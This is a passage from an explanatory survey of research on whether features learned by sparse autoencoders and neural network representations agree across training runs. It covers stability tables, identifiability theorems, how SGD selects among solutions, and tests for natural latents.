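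This figure is an average similarity, so it is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of features that pass a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose each autoencoder's settings to maximise agreement. Similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

They support their case with a theorem about exact sparse descriptions. It assumes that each list of activations combines at most k features, and that no two different combinations of that size give the same activations. Given suitable data, any two dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly must contain the same features, apart from order and scale. For a dictionary of d features, the theorem's data set contains k × (d choose k)² examples. That is about 940,000 examples for 16 features and k = 3, but about 10²⁴ for 16,384 features and the same k, far more than the 500 million tokens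 (words or parts of words) used for training. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but does not guarantee it for these autoencoders.

In a simulation with 80 true features, TopK autoencoders with 160 features matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but autoencoders from different runs matched each other with only 0.77. The extra capacity allowed several good ways to represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones.

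Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between training runs for ReLU autoencoders than for TopK autoencoders, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that Song's ReLU autoencoders had many rarely active features, which lowered their average agreement.

### Unstable features within a stable subspace

In a larger follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as present in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%.

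The table compares several kinds of autoencoder. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60% | 4% |

These results match Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU autoencoders are more stable, but those autoencoders also reconstruct the activations less well. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the main TopK autoencoders only to about 8%.

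Unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to details of spelling or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As with the rare hail in Bob's weather records, choosing one such feature over another makes little difference to the score.

However, the directions of the unstable features lay mostly in a region with fewer dimensions than that of the stable features, and this smaller region was similar from run to run. In a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 had directions with no special arrangement and 20 lay in a single plane. Runs recovered the 80 almost every time, but each feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found the plane but chose different directions within it, much as factor analysis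 does not determine the rotation. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

They also pooled features from several runs, built a new autoencoder from the most stable ones, meaning those that recur across runs, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Longer training made some of its features less stable, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help reconstruction.

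*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, recommends presenting an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

### Near-identifiability

Researchers can also compare a network's whole representation (the list of activations at some layer) without dividing it into features. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement between runs from agreement with the truth.

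Let f and f′ be the representations from any two solutions that minimise the expected loss. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable if some transformation h from an allowed class always gives

‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε,

where the left side is the largest distance between the two representations over almost all inputs. Structural near-identifiability instead requires that a transformed f lie within ε of the hidden quantities that generated the data. Runs can therefore agree with each other without recovering those quantities.

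The definition compares only solutions with exactly the lowest loss, so it doesn't cover the rest of a near-optimal set. Its ε limits how far apart the solutions' representations can be and does not allow for a slightly higher loss.

The main theorem applies when all the best solutions produce the same outputs. Let g be the part of the network that turns the representation into the output. If g preserves distances exactly, the distance between two inputs' representations must equal the distance between their outputs, which is the same in every run. Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances can differ only by a rigid transformation, a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts.

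If g locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the representations match up to a rigid transformation with

ε = c√(2L + L²),

where c does not depend on L. The square root makes this a demanding condition. Reducing the distortion from 10% to 1% lowers the bound only from 0.46c to 0.14c.

Independent component analysis can then remove the rotation, as it can when factors are not normally distributed. Nelson and colleagues prove that small errors in the representation remain controlled during this step.

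They tested the theory on small autoencoders for handwritten digits and found that runs agreed more closely when the decoder distorted distances less. They also compared pairs of trained models. The next table shows the average distance remaining between the two representations after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the representation's diameter. ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

| Alignment | Pythia 160M | ResNet-18 |
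|---|---|---|
| Reordering components | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rigid transformation | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear transformation | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Independent component analysis, which did not use one model to align the other, achieved 25% of the improvement available from a rigid transformation for Pythia, 40% for ResNet-18, and nearly 60% for autoencoders trained to fill in missing parts of their input. Substantial differences remained even after the best linear alignment.

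In another experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested whether the choice of components matters in practice by using a model of cell images to predict whether a particular gene had been altered. For the gene MTOR, independent component analysis gave a score of 0.705, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a random rotation of the same standardised representation gave 0.679. The two versions contain the same information, but the classifier splits on one component at a time, so its score can depend on which components it is given.

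### Training as a selection rule

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the idea that large models converge on similar representations even when their designs and data differ. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study a simple case in which the outcome depends on the training method. Their networks multiply the input by a fixed matrix, then by a series of trainable matrices, then by another fixed matrix.

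Most of the best solutions in this model have different representations. If a network multiplies by W1 and then W2, we can replace them with T⁻¹W1 and W2T, for any invertible matrix T, without changing their product, and so without changing the output or the loss. But the representation between the two layers changes, and if T stretches some directions more than others, no combination of rotation and overall rescaling can undo the change.

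Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, adjusts the weights after looking at a small random sample of the data. In a standard approximation, it minimises

expected loss + η × expected squared size of the gradient,

where η is the size of the steps and the gradient measures how sharply the loss changes with the weights. As η approaches zero, this rule selects the solutions with the smallest expected squared gradient from among those with the lowest loss.

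For example, suppose a two-layer network learns to copy two independent inputs of equal variance, and the target outputs contain equal noise. The first layer could multiply the first input by t, and the second could divide it by t again. The loss is the same for every t, but the expected squared gradient is proportional to

t² + 1/t² + 2.

This is 4 when t = 1 and 6.25 when t = 2, so the rule selects t = 1. Rotating the hidden layer and then reversing the rotation doesn't change the gradient's size, so the rule doesn't determine the rotation.

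Ziyin and Chuang prove that in general the selected solutions match at every layer, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth and their inputs differ by an invertible linear transformation. The proof covers the solutions that minimise this approximate objective, but does not show that stochastic gradient descent always reaches them.

Changing the training method can change which representations a network learns. Suppose two networks learn the same outputs, but one receives the first input multiplied by 4. Both are trained with no gradient term and a small amount of weight decay, which penalises large weights. The hidden layer of the network with the scaled input then represents the first input at twice the scale of the second, while the other network represents both at the same scale. With infinitely small training steps and no weight decay, the representation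 still depends on the initial weights.

Ziyin and Chuang also list differences in the data, transformed output labels, and failure to reach the lowest loss as causes of mismatch. Real models score only about 0.2 on a common measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

Training can therefore select one of several solutions with equal loss, but which one it selects depends on the training method as well as the data. In this model, the solutions related by T also contain the same information, because T is invertible. The rule selects among their geometries, which do not affect conditional entropy.

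### Testing mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell expect many optimised systems to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit systems that need compact descriptions. It is also the largest redund, so it should suit systems that cannot rely on any single input. They offer this as a suggestion from their theorems, not as an experimental result.

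The studies of trained networks described here measure reconstruction, sparsity or similarity, so they do not test this prediction directly. Agreement between runs is not enough to show that a latent is natural. If training on the noisy-copy pair always favoured X, every run would agree on X, even though Y has the same total error. Disagreement between individual features also does not show that the whole latent is unnatural, because two runs can divide the same information into different features.

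A direct test would first have to specify the observables, which could be the activations at two distant places in the same text. The latent could be a feature computed from the first observable, which would then determine it automatically. The researcher would still have to estimate the mediation error and the redundancy error for the second observable. Neither error can be derived from a cosine similarity or a reconstruction error.
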